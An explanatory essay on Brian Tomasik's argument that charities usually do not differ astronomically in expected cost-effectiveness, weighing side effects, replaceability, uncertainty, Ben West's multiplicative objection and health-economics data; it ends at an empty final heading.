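# Brian Tomasik's argument that charities do not differ astronomically in cost-effectiveness

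## What did Tomasik claim, and whom was he answering?

Effective altruists try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good with their money and time. Many of them think charities differ enormously in cost-effectiveness, the good done per dollar, so where a person gives can matter more than how much. Brian Tomasik, who writes about reducing suffering and co-founded the Foundational Research Institute, also thinks charities differ a lot. But in *Why charities usually don't differ astronomically in expected cost-effectiveness* (2014), he argued that some effective altruists overestimate the differences, in a few cases to an impossible degree.

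He was disputing two claims. One was that charities differ in cost-effectiveness "by thousands of times", which Tomasik took to be partly a marketing line and partly a sincere belief. *Donors vastly underestimate differences in charities' effectiveness* (Caviola and colleagues, 2020) recounts the usual example. Training one guide dog costs about $50,000, while surgery for trachoma, an eye infection that can end in blindness, costs less than $50, so the price of one dog would keep a thousand people from going blind. Supporters also cite health economists' estimates of cost per DALY (disability-adjusted life year, or one year of healthy life lost to illness or early death). The claim was still in use years after Tomasik's criticism. *Distribution of cost-effectiveness*, an EA Forum wiki entry last edited in April 2023, puts some causes thousands of times above others and calls the distribution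 heavy-tailed, which means that a few cases are far larger than the typical one.

The other claim was that influencing the far future is 10^30 times more important than solving today's problems. Tomasik attributed this figure to a naive comparison between the number of people alive now and the number who might live later. The usual source for the number of future people is a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

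### The astronomical waste argument

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many potential lives humanity loses by delaying the settlement of space. He took the Virgo Supercluster, which includes our galaxy, to contain about 10^13 stars. A civilisation with advanced nanotechnology might use each star to power 10^42 computer operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10^17 per second, so the supercluster could run 10^38 simulated human minds at once. If a life lasts roughly a century, each century of delay loses about 10^38 lives, or some 10^29 every second. Bostrom also gave a more cautious estimate for readers who doubt that simulated people are possible. If an average star supported 10^10 biological humans, the supercluster would hold 10^23 people, and delay would lose more than 10^13 potential lives per second.

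On these numbers speed looks like everything, but Bostrom drew a different lesson. Galaxies last for billions of years, whereas nothing people do now could hurry or delay colonisation by more than years or decades. Far more hangs on whether it happens at all. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, and Bostrom accordingly reckoned that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. By existential risk he meant the risk of an outcome that annihilates Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. For a standard utilitarian, he concluded, "Maximize expected aggregate utility!" simplifies to "Minimize existential risk!" (Nick Beckstead later widened the goal to trajectory changes, lasting changes in how the long-term future unfolds, of which preventing extinction is the extreme case.)

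Tomasik does not show the division that yields 10^30, but it can easily be reconstructed. In one example he supposes about 10^40 future people, and dividing that by the roughly 10^10 people alive today gives 10^30. The mistake is to treat this ratio of numbers of people as a ratio of how much a dollar achieves.

Suppose that a good future has value V, and that a dollar spent on preventing extinction raises the chance of that future by p. A dollar spent on a rural clinic does direct good b for the patients and also changes the chance of a good future by q. The first dollar is then worth pV and the second qV + b. If q is exactly zero, the ratio between them grows with V without limit and can reach 10^30. If q is not zero, and V is large enough to make b negligible, the ratio is about p/q, which does not depend on V. Tomasik in effect objects that it is a mistake to treat q as zero, because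 everything people do now may affect the whole far future. It would take "razor-thin exactness" to hold the expected impact of one set of actions 10^30 times below that of another.

That seems right, but p could still be a million times q, which would make the clinic a million times less cost-effective. Showing that the difference is only a hundredfold takes a good deal more argument than ruling out a factor of 10^30.

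### The numbers and their limits

Tomasik argued that most charities differ by no more than hundreds of times in how much good an extra dollar can be expected to do. The claims he disputed require differences of three or thirty orders of magnitude, where each order is a factor of ten. He suspected that many charities differ by at most about 10 to 100 times, and that within a given field the factor is below about 5, though his introduction allows 10. He also doubted that a good meta-charity, one that raises money for other charities, is more than about 5 times as effective as a good ordinary charity for the same cause. These figures are one well-informed person's judgements and don't come from a dataset, and he described his sketch of the whole distribution as off-the-cuff.

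A factor of 5 matters, because moving a gift from the worse charity to the better one does as much good as giving the worse one five times the money. Tomasik wanted people to keep spending substantial resources on finding good charities. He objected to the habit of sorting charities into effective and ineffective ones. Ben West replied within the month on the blog Philosophy for Programmers, in *Why Charities Might Differ in Effectiveness by Many Orders of Magnitude* (2014). In the comments there, Tomasik said he mainly aimed to tone down "extreme claims". He thought a local orchestra might plausibly be hundreds of times less effective than a top effective-altruist charity, but probably not thousands.

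Tomasik's thesis concerns expected cost-effectiveness, the good that an extra dollar is expected to do. If charities bought lottery tickets, the winners would turn out to be a million times as effective as the losers, but no donor could have told them apart in advance. So a charity's spectacular success is a counterexample only if someone could have predicted it.

Tomasik also specifies that a charity's expected value is the estimate someone would reach after studying it for many years. A newcomer who knows nothing about an organisation might sensibly put its value at zero, and any other charity would then beat it by an infinite factor. Years of study would almost always turn up something that moves the estimate above or below zero. This definition is reasonable, but it makes the thesis hard to test because nobody has studied most charities for that long.

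The thesis is also about marginal donations, meaning what the next dollar adds compared with what would happen if the donor did not give it. Lighting the White House may be worth thousands of times more per dollar than most things a donor could fund, but somebody already pays that bill. A charity's average results are therefore not enough to establish what another dollar would add.

Tomasik limits his claim to charities that most people would reasonably consider potentially important for the world, say the best half of organisations registered under section 501(c)(3) of the US tax code, the usual category for American charities. This excludes an organisation that secretly burned its donations, and perhaps painting galleries too. The restriction makes his position easier to defend because it removes many of the weakest cases.

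He also assumes a single moral framework, "a not-too-weird total consequentialism of some sort", which judges acts by their results and adds up well-being across everyone who will ever live. Two donors with different values can rate the same charities very differently without contradicting him, because comparing across frameworks requires an exchange rate, and he does not offer one. Bostrom shows how much the choice of framework can matter. He considers a utilitarian who cares only about people who exist now or will come to exist anyway, and who sees no real chance that anyone now living will enjoy the resources of space. For that person, Bostrom wrote, extinction is a large disaster in the same broad range as poverty, hunger and disease. On this view, the astronomical gap disappears even without Tomasik's arguments.

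A ratio also needs a zero point, and Tomasik sets his at burning the money. Even that does a little good, since it makes everyone else's money worth slightly more. The choice of zero can change the ratio a great deal. Two charities that score 100 and 1 differ by a factor of 100. If the zero moves up by 0.9, the same charities score 99.1 and 0.1, a factor of 991.

The same arithmetic explains one of the two exceptions he grants. The ratio between a typical charity and one extremely close to zero is huge. The other exception is at the far ends of the distribution, where a rare few charities sit "at least for a brief period", much as a few investments beat the market by a wide margin for a while. This second exception is awkward for his argument because effective altruists look for charities at the far end of the distribution, though how much it matters depends largely on how long the period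 lasts.

### Size and sign

Tomasik's factors compare the sizes of charities' total effects, whether good or bad. A charity within a factor of 100 of the best may therefore be doing a hundredth as much harm as the best does good. He expects that in many cases a randomly chosen charity does net harm through its side effects, for instance by drawing able people away from better work. He wrote that the sign of the local orchestra's effect "might very well be negative".

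Gina, a commenter on West's post, objected that this stretches the word "astronomically". If one charity scores −5 and another +400, the ratio of sizes is only 80, yet most people would call the two vastly different. Tomasik agreed that the difference was still big. This limits how useful the thesis is to donors, because knowing that two charities have effects of similar size doesn't tell them whether the second does good or harm.

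### From a conversation in 2008 to the handbook

Tomasik's idea began in 2008, when he asked people at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, what insanely important projects they had under way. They described work in mathematics, philosophy and cognitive science, and none of it struck him as 10^30 times, or even 10 times, better than what capable academics were doing elsewhere. He concluded at the time that perhaps the institute's work was not so important, but later decided that he had undervalued the academics.

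He told this story in *Charity Cost-Effectiveness in an Uncertain World* (2013), an essay on the Center on Long-Term Risk's website about how to choose between charities when most of their effects are hard to foresee. He also wrote there that if 1,000 papers already existed on future suffering, the subject he cares about most, he would rather add 1,000 papers on dung beetles than one more on future suffering. A section of the essay on why charities do not differ by many orders of magnitude in cost-effectiveness grew so long that he moved it into a separate essay.

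According to the summaries in *Brian Tomasik on charity*, Tomasik first published the new essay on 5 January 2014 and last updated it substantially on 16 September 2017. The team behind the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, later reposted it as a "classic". Tomasik commented below the repost that eight years on he still thought the essay was basically correct. He wrote the comment for a review of the movement's first decade of writing, which accepted reviews from 15 December 2021 to 15 January 2022. Lizka (2022) quoted it that May in *Results from the First Decade Review*, which announced that the essay had won a $500 third prize.

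In the same comment, Tomasik wrote that the argument is more plausible the more one expects many parts of society to shape the future. Differences between charities would be somewhat larger if a small group will have dramatically more influence than the rest of the world, donors can identify that group in advance, and it is not already extremely well known.

Both of Tomasik's essays are now listed among criticisms of cost-effectiveness estimates in *More to explore on 'Differences in Impact'*, the further reading for a chapter of the movement's handbook. *Variation in cost-effectiveness*, an older reference entry from Effective Altruism Concepts, cited the 2014 essay as "Why charities don't differ astronomically in cost-effectiveness", perhaps following an earlier version of the title. That wording omits "usually" and "expected", and most of the limits described above depend on one of those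 words.

### The five arguments

Tomasik supports the thesis with five arguments, which he calls weak and does not expect to hold in every case. The first is that every charity has a direct effect (the result it aims at, such as lives saved) and many flow-through effects (indirect ones, including effects on the far future). A charity ten times better on its main measure is unlikely to be ten times better on all the others. The second is replaceability, meaning that the more outstanding a charity is, the more likely someone else would have funded it anyway, so one donor's dollar adds less than it seems to. The third is cross-fertilization, meaning that people, money and ideas move between causes, so even a cause that looks useless in itself supplies them to other causes or draws them away. The fourth is that anyone who believes they have found an astonishingly good idea has probably either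 made a mistake or found something others would soon have thought of. The fifth and most speculative is that one person's choice has logical implications for the choices of everyone whose mind works in a similar way, perhaps including vast numbers of future people, so even a small act of short-term help could matter astronomically.

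## Do side effects and uncertainty shrink the gap between two charities?

Tomasik illustrates the argument from flow-through effects with two invented charities. For each dollar, charity A scores 1,000 on its main measure and charity B scores 1. He then adds three side effects, on which A scores 10, 40 and −20 and B scores 0.5, 6.5 and −1. The ratio of the totals is

(1000 + 10 + 40 − 20) / (1 + 0.5 + 6.5 − 1) = 1030 / 7 ≈ 147

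so a gap of 1,000 has become a gap of 147.

Nearly all of the change comes from B. Side effects add 3 per cent to A's score but multiply B's by seven, and most of B's new total comes from one side effect worth 6.5. Without that side effect, A's total would be 990 and B's 0.5, and the ratio would rise to 1,980. Side effects therefore narrow a gap only if they are large relative to the weaker charity's direct effect and do not grow in proportion to direct effects. If each of A's side effects had been 1,000 times B's, the ratio would have stayed at 1,000.

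The table gives both charities the same net side effect and shows what happens to the gap.

| Side effect added to each | A's total | B's total | Size of the gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1,000.1 | 1.1 | 909 |
| 1 | 1,001 | 2 | about 500 |
| 10 | 1,010 | 11 | 92 |
| 100 | 1,100 | 101 | 11 |
| −0.9 | 999.1 | 0.1 | 9,991 |
| −10 | 990 | −9 | 110, and B does harm |

A side effect of 10 is very large compared with B's direct effect but only 1 per cent of A's. This makes the argument more plausible, because some side effects come from spending money at all. For an international health charity, Tomasik lists improving measurement in the field, getting people in rich countries to care about global health, and training staff, which even a badly chosen programme can do. He adds in a footnote that the staff might have learned as much in another job, or done something better there, so only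 the difference from what they would otherwise have done counts.

Tomasik grants that the argument fails if one or two effects dominate the others. He thinks this is more likely for saving lives than for papers on dung beetles, whose value lies mainly in the methods and young scientists they help to develop. Health charities in poor countries may do over 100 times as much direct good as those in rich ones, but he expects the gap to be smaller once side effects are counted, because people in rich countries contribute more to world output on average and their culture spreads further. He isn't sure that either influence is good, and he still prefers to support charities in poor countries.

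Tomasik once thought that unknown side effects could be left out because they are as likely to be good as bad. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, he imagines arguing with his 2005 self about safer seat belts. Seat belts prevent injuries, which is good, but they also keep more people alive to eat chickens and fish. Safer cars encourage driving and hence car parks, which Tomasik counts as a benefit because they leave less room for wild animals to live short and painful lives. More driving also worsens climate change, which could make the world less stable. Each new effect reverses the verdict, so anyone who stops counting and assumes that the rest cancels out will get an answer that depends on where they stopped. The example is a good reason to take side effects seriously, but a much weaker reason to think they bring charities closer together, since Tomasik doesn't estimate the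 size of any of them.

### People who move between causes

Tomasik puts a figure on cross-fertilization. He reasons that if cause W is useless in itself, but 5 per cent of the people it attracts go on to cause X, then bringing someone into W is about 5 per cent as good as bringing someone into X. This would limit the gap to a factor of about 20. The same limit applies per dollar only if a dollar recruits about as many people to W as to X.

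People can also move the other way. Suppose every 100 recruits to W send 5 people on to X, while W's growth draws 4 people away from X. The net gain is one person, so X does 100 times as much good as W. If W draws away 5, it does no net good, and if it draws away 10, it does a twentieth as much harm as X does good. Tomasik acknowledges this movement and replies that the two flows are unlikely to cancel exactly. He is right, but the gap can exceed the limit even if they only nearly cancel. If the number drawn away were equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, the gap would exceed 100 one time in five and 1,000 one time in fifty.

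Surveys of effective altruists give some idea of how people actually move between causes. In Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2019*, 42 per cent of the 1,944 people who answered the question had changed cause since joining the movement. Global poverty was the most common cause to leave, making up 57 per cent of the answers about previous causes. Just over half of the switchers chose the long-term future when they had to pick one broad cause. Few people seem to have switched to global poverty, since 84 per cent of those who picked it had never changed cause.

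Hurford and Barnett (2017), in *Have EA priorities changed over time*, compared 184 people's answers from 2015 and 2017. About 20 per cent had raised AI to a top or near-top priority, and 4 per cent had dropped it from that level. For poverty, 5 per cent had raised it and 9 per cent had dropped it. Some people therefore shifted away from AI or towards poverty over this period, but more shifted the opposite way.

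For a donor who cares most about the long-term future, these figures suggest that global poverty has been a useful source of recruits. They are much less informative about charities in general, because everyone surveyed already belonged to a movement that discusses these causes side by side, and nobody knows how many switchers would have reached their second cause without the first.

Tomasik gave a smaller figure for less closely related charities in the comments on Philosophy for Programmers. He supposed that 1 in 25 of the people a local farm sanctuary solicits later find the main Farm Sanctuary organisation, and that Farm Sanctuary is at least a tenth as cost-effective as Vegan Outreach, which hands out leaflets. By this route alone, the local sanctuary would have at least 1/250 of Vegan Outreach's effect. Gina objected that most of those people might have found a more effective charity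 if the local sanctuary had never existed. Tomasik agreed that the local sanctuary might do net harm. The 1/250 therefore counts only one of the sanctuary's effects, and the others could cancel much of it.

One project can also advance another. Tomasik points out that campaigns for animal welfare laws, like the ballot initiative Proposition 2, teach many people about cruelty on farms. So they can spread concern for animals too, which is why an activist might think that persuading people to become vegetarian matters far more. Once a law protects dogs, activists can point out that it would be illegal to treat a dog the way farmers treat pigs. Until someone has done much more analysis, Tomasik would treat welfare laws and vegetarian outreach as roughly comparable. He also borrows the phrase "fungibility of good" from Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, for cases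 where solving one problem frees people to work on another. Ending the worst abuse of laboratory animals might free activists to help the far more numerous animals on farms. It might also draw more attention and money to laboratory animals, at the expense of farm animals.

### Homeopaths Without Borders

Tomasik uses Homeopaths Without Borders, which takes homeopathic treatment to poor communities, to show how unlikely it is that a charity has zero impact. The remedies have no mechanistic effect on health, but some patients may feel cared for, while others may go without treatment that works. Volunteers see poverty first-hand, which might lead them to more useful work later, but without the charity some of them might already have been doing useful work.

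Tomasik's main calculation concerns donations diverted from other charities. Suppose Homeopaths Without Borders spends a fifth of its budget on fundraising, so that each fundraising dollar brings in five. Out of a $100 gift, $20 goes to fundraising and raises another $100. If 5 per cent of that would otherwise have gone to charities like Oxfam or UNICEF, they lose $5. On this count alone, the gift does 5 per cent as much harm as the same gift to Oxfam does good. The choice of a fifth doesn't affect the result, because the fraction cancels out.

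Taken literally, the process would never end. The second $100 would raise a third, and Oxfam would lose $5 every time. Tomasik notes that in practice, extra fundraising usually brings in less than the average. If each round raised half as much as the one before, the gift would bring in $50, then $25 and so on, for a total of $100, and Oxfam would still lose $5.

The 5 per cent is his own assumption, and evidence on how far charities take one another's donors is mixed. Adena and Hager (2024), in *Does Online Fundraising Increase Charitable Giving?*, randomly assigned 7,686 German postal codes either to see Save the Children's fundraising videos on Facebook or to see none. Over the two-week campaign and the rest of the year, Save the Children gained about €17.65 per million inhabitants per day, while online gifts to 23 similar charities fell by an estimated €25 to €59, depending on the method.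 On these estimates, the other charities lost more than Save the Children gained, but the uncertainty is wide and the €25 estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2022), in *Lift and Shift*, found a different pattern for major appeals. Donations to the charity behind the appeal rose and did not fall back later. Donations to other charities also rose at first, but a later drop offset the rise. This suggests that a large appeal affects the timing of donations to other charities more than the total.

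Neither study covers homeopathy, whose supporters may be unusual donors. Tomasik considers the possibility that the charity mostly attracts believers in homeopathy and gets them interested in international health. If 5 per cent of them later learn that the remedies don't work but stay in the field, the charity could do good on balance. He thinks only empirical research could settle whether its net effect is good or bad. This example makes a net effect of exactly zero hard to believe, but a small one, good or bad, remains possible.

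### Do the effects add or multiply?

All these calculations add side effects to direct effects, but Ben West argued in his reply on Philosophy for Programmers that many of the things that make a charity effective multiply together. He began with cities. A city that grows by 10 per cent, then grows by 5 per cent, then shrinks by 2 per cent ends up at 1.10 × 1.05 × 0.98 times its original size. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and sums of many independent random quantities tend towards a bell curve. The logarithms of city sizes therefore form a bell curve, and the sizes themselves follow a lognormal distribution, with a few cities far larger than the rest.

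A charity's logistics, its publicity and the number of bednets it hands out might multiply rather than add. If so, charities could differ enormously without any of them being outstanding at everything. West simulated charities with ten independent qualities, each drawn at random between 0 and 10. The totals clustered around 50 when he added the qualities, but the charities differed by many orders of magnitude when he multiplied them.

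In the multiplied version, two charities picked at random would typically differ by a factor of about 20, and by a factor of more than 1,000 only about 12 per cent of the time. A charity better than 999 in every 1,000 would be about 800 times as effective as the median one. So even in West's model most pairs fall within Tomasik's range, but a donor who can identify the very best charities in advance gains far more. The ten qualities and their range are invented, however, so the model can't show how much real charities differ.

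West also proposed a simpler formula, I = D × F, where I is a charity's total impact, D is its direct impact, and F is a multiplier for its flow-through effects. He wrote that E[DF] = E[D]E[F], where E means the expected value, and concluded that a 1,000-fold difference in direct impact would remain a 1,000-fold difference overall.

The conclusion depends on two assumptions that he does not state. First, the equation holds only when D and F are uncorrelated. He justifies it by "linearity of expectations", but that rule covers sums, and this is a product. Suppose D is equally likely to be 500 or 1,500, and F is 1.5 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The averages are 1,000 and 1, yet the average of the product is 750. Second, the formula preserves the gap only if both charities have the same expected F. If expected F is 0.2 for the stronger charity and 2 for the weaker one, a 1,000-fold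 gap falls to 100-fold.

Tomasik replied in the comments that a charity's capabilities can indeed multiply, though he expected other donors to have funded much of what was outstanding already. He denied that its effects on the world multiply to any important degree. Suppose the total good in the world is peace, P, times philosophical progress, Q. A charity that raises them by small amounts p and q changes the total to

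(P + p)(Q + q) = PQ + pQ + qP + pq

If P and Q are both 100 and p and q are both 0.01, then pQ and qP are each 1, while pq is only 0.0001. The total gain is therefore almost exactly the sum of the two separate effects, pQ and qP. The pq term is so small because even a charity that works twice as hard as another cannot double the amount of peace in the world.

This answers West's suggestion that scientific progress is worth more in peacetime, but not his bednet example. West accepted for the sake of argument that flow-through effects add to one another, but replied that each still scales with the direct effect. Handing out twice as many nets should also double the extra years of schooling that result. Total impact is then I = D × (F₁ + F₂ + …), where D is the direct effect and each F is a flow-through multiplier, so the gap between the two charities remains.

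Tomasik answered that training, research, publicity and donor cultivation do not differ 1,000-fold between international health charities. Both seem to be right about some side effects, since extra schooling depends on how many children stay healthy, while staff training depends more on how the charity spends its money. A fairer formula would be I = D × F + S, where S stands for the side effects that don't depend on results. The table above shows how different values of S change a 1,000-fold gap when F is 1 for both charities. The remaining disagreement is about the size of S, which neither measured.

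The multiplying view reappeared in *Effectiveness is a conjunction of multipliers*, a post on the EA Forum. It describes Ana, a software engineer who buys socks for her colleagues. Giving them to a homeless person would do 40 times as much good, giving them to the world's poorest people would do 10 times as much as that, and so on through eight steps to a factor of 20,480,000. Three of those steps are earning more, giving away a larger share, and taking risks for a chance at a much larger sum. Together they account for a factor of 320, so the claimed difference in what a dollar buys is a factor of 64,000.

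After a reader cited Tomasik's essays, another commenter under the post largely agreed with him, writing that the side effects of the socks "totally overwhelm" the direct benefit and are probably at least a thousandth as large as the effects of founding a charity. Ana would then be doing good or harm by accident. But the commenter added that people can also deliberately look for projects with the most valuable side effects, which is a difficulty for Tomasik. If training scientists matters more than the papers they write, a donor can fund a charity that trains scientists well. Training is then the direct effect, and a large gap between charities may open again.

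### What more uncertainty does to the ratio

Tomasik also argues that uncertainty tends to bring charities closer together, which he calls "effectiveness entropy". If a charity's side effects are independent, the variance of its total impact (the square of the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread) is the sum of their variances. Sixteen such side effects with a standard deviation of 1 each give a total with a standard deviation of 4. Every new consideration makes the total more uncertain, and a charity whose expected effect is close to zero will probably have an actual effect some way from zero.

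Suppose charity A has an expected effect of 1,000 per dollar and charity B an expected effect of 1, and the uncertainty in each estimate follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100. There is then an even chance that B's actual effect, positive or negative, is larger than about 67 in size. A's will probably be fairly near 1,000, so A's actual effect is typically about 15 times the size of B's. It would be more than 100 times the size only about 8 per cent of the time, even though the ratio of the expected values is 1,000.

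The second ratio is the one that matters to a donor, because B's effect of 67 is almost as likely to be harm as benefit and averages 1 over all the possibilities. Tomasik raises this objection himself and concedes it. Someone who must make an irrevocable choice now and has done the calculations correctly should go by the expected values and ignore the variance. If charity X has an expected value of 0 and charity Y has an expected value of 1,000, it would be a mistake to think better of X merely because further study would move its estimate away from zero.

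His argument does support a prediction about later estimates. Suppose that research reduces the standard deviation of each estimate from 100 to 80. The new estimates will then differ from the old ones with a standard deviation of 60, because 60² + 80² = 100². B's new estimate will typically be about 40 in absolute value, so the ratio will fall from 1,000 to about 25. Tomasik's thesis is about estimates made after years of study, so the variance argument supports it. But the argument doesn't help a donor who has only today's estimates. Research would also hardly ever change the decision in this example, since B would have to overtake a charity that starts 999 points ahead.

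Further study doesn't always narrow the ratio. Tomasik notes that it can only widen the ratio between two charities with the same expected value. The outcome also depends on the kind of uncertainty, so West's objection applies here too. The calculation above assumes that B's effect could be 100 points above or below its estimate, as it could if large side effects add to a small direct one. If the uncertainty is instead about multipliers, either charity might turn out to be ten times better or ten times worse than expected. When both estimates are equally uncertain in this way, research is as likely to widen a 1,000-fold gap as to narrow it, and B's effect never changes sign.

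## Do donors and data leave large gaps between charities?

Tomasik's argument from replaceability depends on money following impressive work. For example, brilliant startup founders find investors, and leading academics win grants. He accepts that some academics matter hundreds of times more to their field than others, but not that giving them an extra dollar does hundreds of times more good.

How far this narrows a gap depends on how likely another donor is to step in and what that donor would otherwise do with the money. Suppose a dollar does 1,000 units of good at charity A and 1 unit at charity B, and there is an even chance that someone else would have covered A's dollar. If that person would otherwise waste the money, a gift to A adds 500 units. If they would otherwise give it to a charity worth 800 units per dollar, the gift adds 900. Narrowing the gap to 100 to 1 would take a donor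 who is 90 per cent likely to step in and would otherwise waste the money.

The reduction seems to be about half for mosquito nets. In August 2026, GiveWell's *Announcing Our Largest Grant to Date* described a $276 million grant to the Against Malaria Foundation for 92 million nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell thinks half of these nets would have reached people anyway, but still expects the grant to avert about 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. Such estimates can be too optimistic. GiveWell had underestimated how many people would get nets without its campaigns, according to its *Progress on Issues We Identified During Top Charities Red Teaming*, and correcting this lowered estimated cost-effectiveness by 20 to 25 per cent.

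Tomasik sees choosing a charity as partly like engineering, where a better machine stays better, and partly like investing, where a bargain disappears once others notice it. He thinks the market for charities is much less efficient than the stock market, because investors all want money while donors don't share a single measure of good. Someone devoted to a cathedral or an art gallery may never switch to peace research, so a gap in cost-effectiveness that exists because donors have different values can last indefinitely.

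Donors who compare causes do seem to narrow the gaps between the charities they consider. Coefficient Giving, a large funder that grew out of GiveWell, raised its 2026 budget for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion. It expected its funding that year to make the value of GiveWell's marginal grants roughly equal to the standard for its own. But *Giving to others* (Plant, McGuire and colleagues, 2025) puts charitable giving at more than $500 billion a year, and a billion dollars is about 0.2 per cent of that. A funder like this can even out the charities it considers and leave the gap between them and other charities largely unchanged. Tomasik allowed for exceptional charities "for a brief period", but GiveWell has supported the Against Malaria Foundation for more than 15 years and still counts nets among the cheapest ways to save lives.

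### Ideas that someone else would have had

Tomasik is also wary of ideas that seem astonishingly good but that nobody funds. Others may have rejected such an idea for a reason its inventor hasn't seen, or the inventor's model may leave something out. If the idea is good, it was probably easy to think of, since people have easy ideas far more often than hard ones, and someone else might soon have thought of it too. If it does the same amount of good every year for a century, and someone else would have thought of it five years later, its inventor adds only a twentieth of the total.

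He makes an exception for people with a record of genius, such as Einstein. The argument is also weak when applied to mosquito nets, because nobody recommends them for their novelty.

Tomasik applied both arguments to Giving What We Can, which encourages people to pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to effective charities. The organisation estimated that it would bring top charities about $60 for every dollar it spent, after allowing for what people would have given anyway. Tomasik got about $20 using less optimistic inputs. He thought even this was too high, because the calculation multiplied several uncertain estimates and because Giving What We Can was already a known success, unlike similar projects that had failed. It also had enough supporters to survive without any one donor, and others could copy a successful version, since tithes and pledges are old ideas. This reasoning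 lies behind his ceiling of about 5 for meta-charities.

The organisation's later figures have moved towards that ceiling. Giving What We Can's *2023–2024 Impact evaluation* put the return at $6 per dollar, down from $30 in 2020–2022. Annual pledge growth was about 40 per cent lower and costs were about 2.5 times as high, which together would reduce the return from $30 to about $7. Some of the extra cost was a one-off, and some reflected diminishing returns. The evaluation also estimated that an average pledger gives $100,000 over the course of the pledge, but credited the organisation with $15,000 after discounting for delay, for gifts to less effective charities and for money people would have given anyway.

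*GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* found that Giving What We Can generated $16 million for charities at a cost of $2.3 million, or about $7 per dollar spent. This is an average return, whereas Tomasik's ceiling applies to the next dollar spent, which probably brings in less. If the earlier figure of $30 per dollar was right, he was too pessimistic about the years it covered, but his doubts about a figure of $60 look well founded.

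### The health data

The best-known evidence for large gaps comes from health economics. Ord (2013), in *The Moral Imperative toward Cost-Effectiveness in Global Health*, used estimates for 108 interventions from the second edition of *Disease Control Priorities in Developing Countries*, or DCP2. The estimates ranged from 0.02 to 300 DALYs averted per $1,000, with a median of 5. This made the best intervention about 15,000 times as cost-effective as the worst and 60 times as cost-effective as the median. Effective altruists often quote rounder figures of 10,000 and 50. Ord knew the estimates were rough, but he pointed out that even if the best interventions were a tenth as good as estimated and the worst were ten times better, they would still differ by a factor of 150.

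The intervention at the bottom is treatment for Kaposi's sarcoma, an illness associated with AIDS. Tomasik's thesis covers roughly the better half of charities, so it leaves out the bottom of the range. The better half of the DCP2 interventions runs from 5 to 300, a factor of 60. Within that half, the data most often cited for differences of thousands of times fit his range of tens to hundreds. But the data describe treatments, not charities, and a charity can deliver a good treatment badly.

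In 2023 Benjamin Todd looked for the same pattern elsewhere. 80,000 Hours, which gives advice on careers that do good, published his results in *How much do solutions to social problems differ in their effectiveness?* The table shows how many times better the top 2.5 per cent of interventions were, on average, than the median and the mean in some of his datasets.

| Interventions compared | Top 2.5% against the median | Top 2.5% against the mean |
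| --- | --- | --- |
| Health in developing countries (DCP2) | 52 | 11 |
| Public health in the UK | 120 | 15 |
| US social policies with positive effects | 68 | 16 |
| Education in low- and middle-income countries | 220 | 20 |
| Reducing greenhouse gas emissions | 18 | 8 |
| Education in the UK | 2.3 | 2.2 |

The mean is the better comparison for someone who would otherwise choose at random, because a random choice is sometimes one of the best. In DCP2 the mean is 23 DALYs per $1,000, more than four times the median. In the larger datasets, the top 2.5 per cent usually did 8 to 20 times as much good as the mean. About 19 per cent of the US social policies did net harm. This fits Tomasik's warning about negative effects, though he expected much of the harm to come from side effects that such studies leave out.

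Averaging the top 2.5 per cent also limits how large the ratio to the mean can be. If no intervention does harm, the top 2.5 per cent can account for at most all of the good, so their average cannot exceed 40 times the mean (100 / 2.5). Ratios of 8 to 20 mean that they account for 20 to 50 per cent of the good. For the best one in a thousand, the limit would be 1,000 times the mean. Todd's figures therefore do not rule out a much larger gain for a donor who can identify the very best options.

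### Why the best estimates tend to fall

Every estimate contains some error, and interventions at the top of a ranking are often there partly because their estimates were too high. A new estimate is unlikely to be too high by as much, so it tends to be lower, an effect called regression to the mean.

DCP2 estimated that insecticide-treated nets avert 90 DALYs per $1,000. By 2022 GiveWell estimated that the Against Malaria Foundation could save a life for just under $5,000 in some countries. If saving a life averts 30 DALYs, a common assumption, that is about 6 DALYs per $1,000, a fifteenth of the earlier figure. Todd thinks the fall is mostly due to error, though some of the best opportunities had also gone by then. On the same assumption, GiveWell's 2026 grant works out at about 7 DALYs per $1,000, so the estimate seems to have settled. Ord's supposition that the best interventions might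 be a tenth as good as they looked was, if anything, slightly too optimistic for nets.

Nobody has scrutinized the median DCP2 intervention as closely as nets, and its figure of 5 might fall too, so we can't conclude that nets are barely better than the median.

Todd also used a method from the researcher Greg Lewis to estimate how large this effect could be. If estimates have a correlation of 0.9 with the true values, the top interventions are about half as good as they look, and if the correlation is 0.5, they are about a fiftieth as good as they look. The true correlation is unknown, but Todd expects it to be well below 0.9 for DCP2.

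Todd had other reasons to adjust the data, some of which narrow the spread and some of which widen it. Childhood vaccination was among the most cost-effective interventions, but the Gates Foundation and aid agencies now fund almost all of it. The malaria death rate in Burkina Faso is about 50 times India's, so the same net can do far more good there. Trials also tend to leave out research and lobbying, which may include some of the best options. Todd guesses that the top 2.5 per cent of measurable interventions within a cause are 3 to 10 times as good as the mean, and probably nearer 3. Including work that nobody can measure in advance might widen the spread by a further 2 to 10 times. Tomasik's factor of 5 within a field is close to the first range, but would be too low if unmeasurable work does widen the spread that much.

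In *Charity Cost-Effectiveness Really Does Follow a Power Law*, Michael Dickens found that 93 interventions from DCP3, the third edition of the health data, fit a power law with an exponent of 1.11. Far enough up such a distribution, interventions ten times as good are about 13 times as rare. A lognormal distribution, which has fewer extreme cases, also fits the data, so the title is overconfident. In Dickens's simulations, large estimation errors made the tail look fatter than it was. If estimates are typically off by 50 per cent, the true exponent is about 1.15, which hardly matters. If they are off by 100 per cent, it is about 1.8, and interventions ten times as good are about 63 times as rare. The history of the bednet estimate suggests that errors that large are quite possible.

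### From treatments to charities

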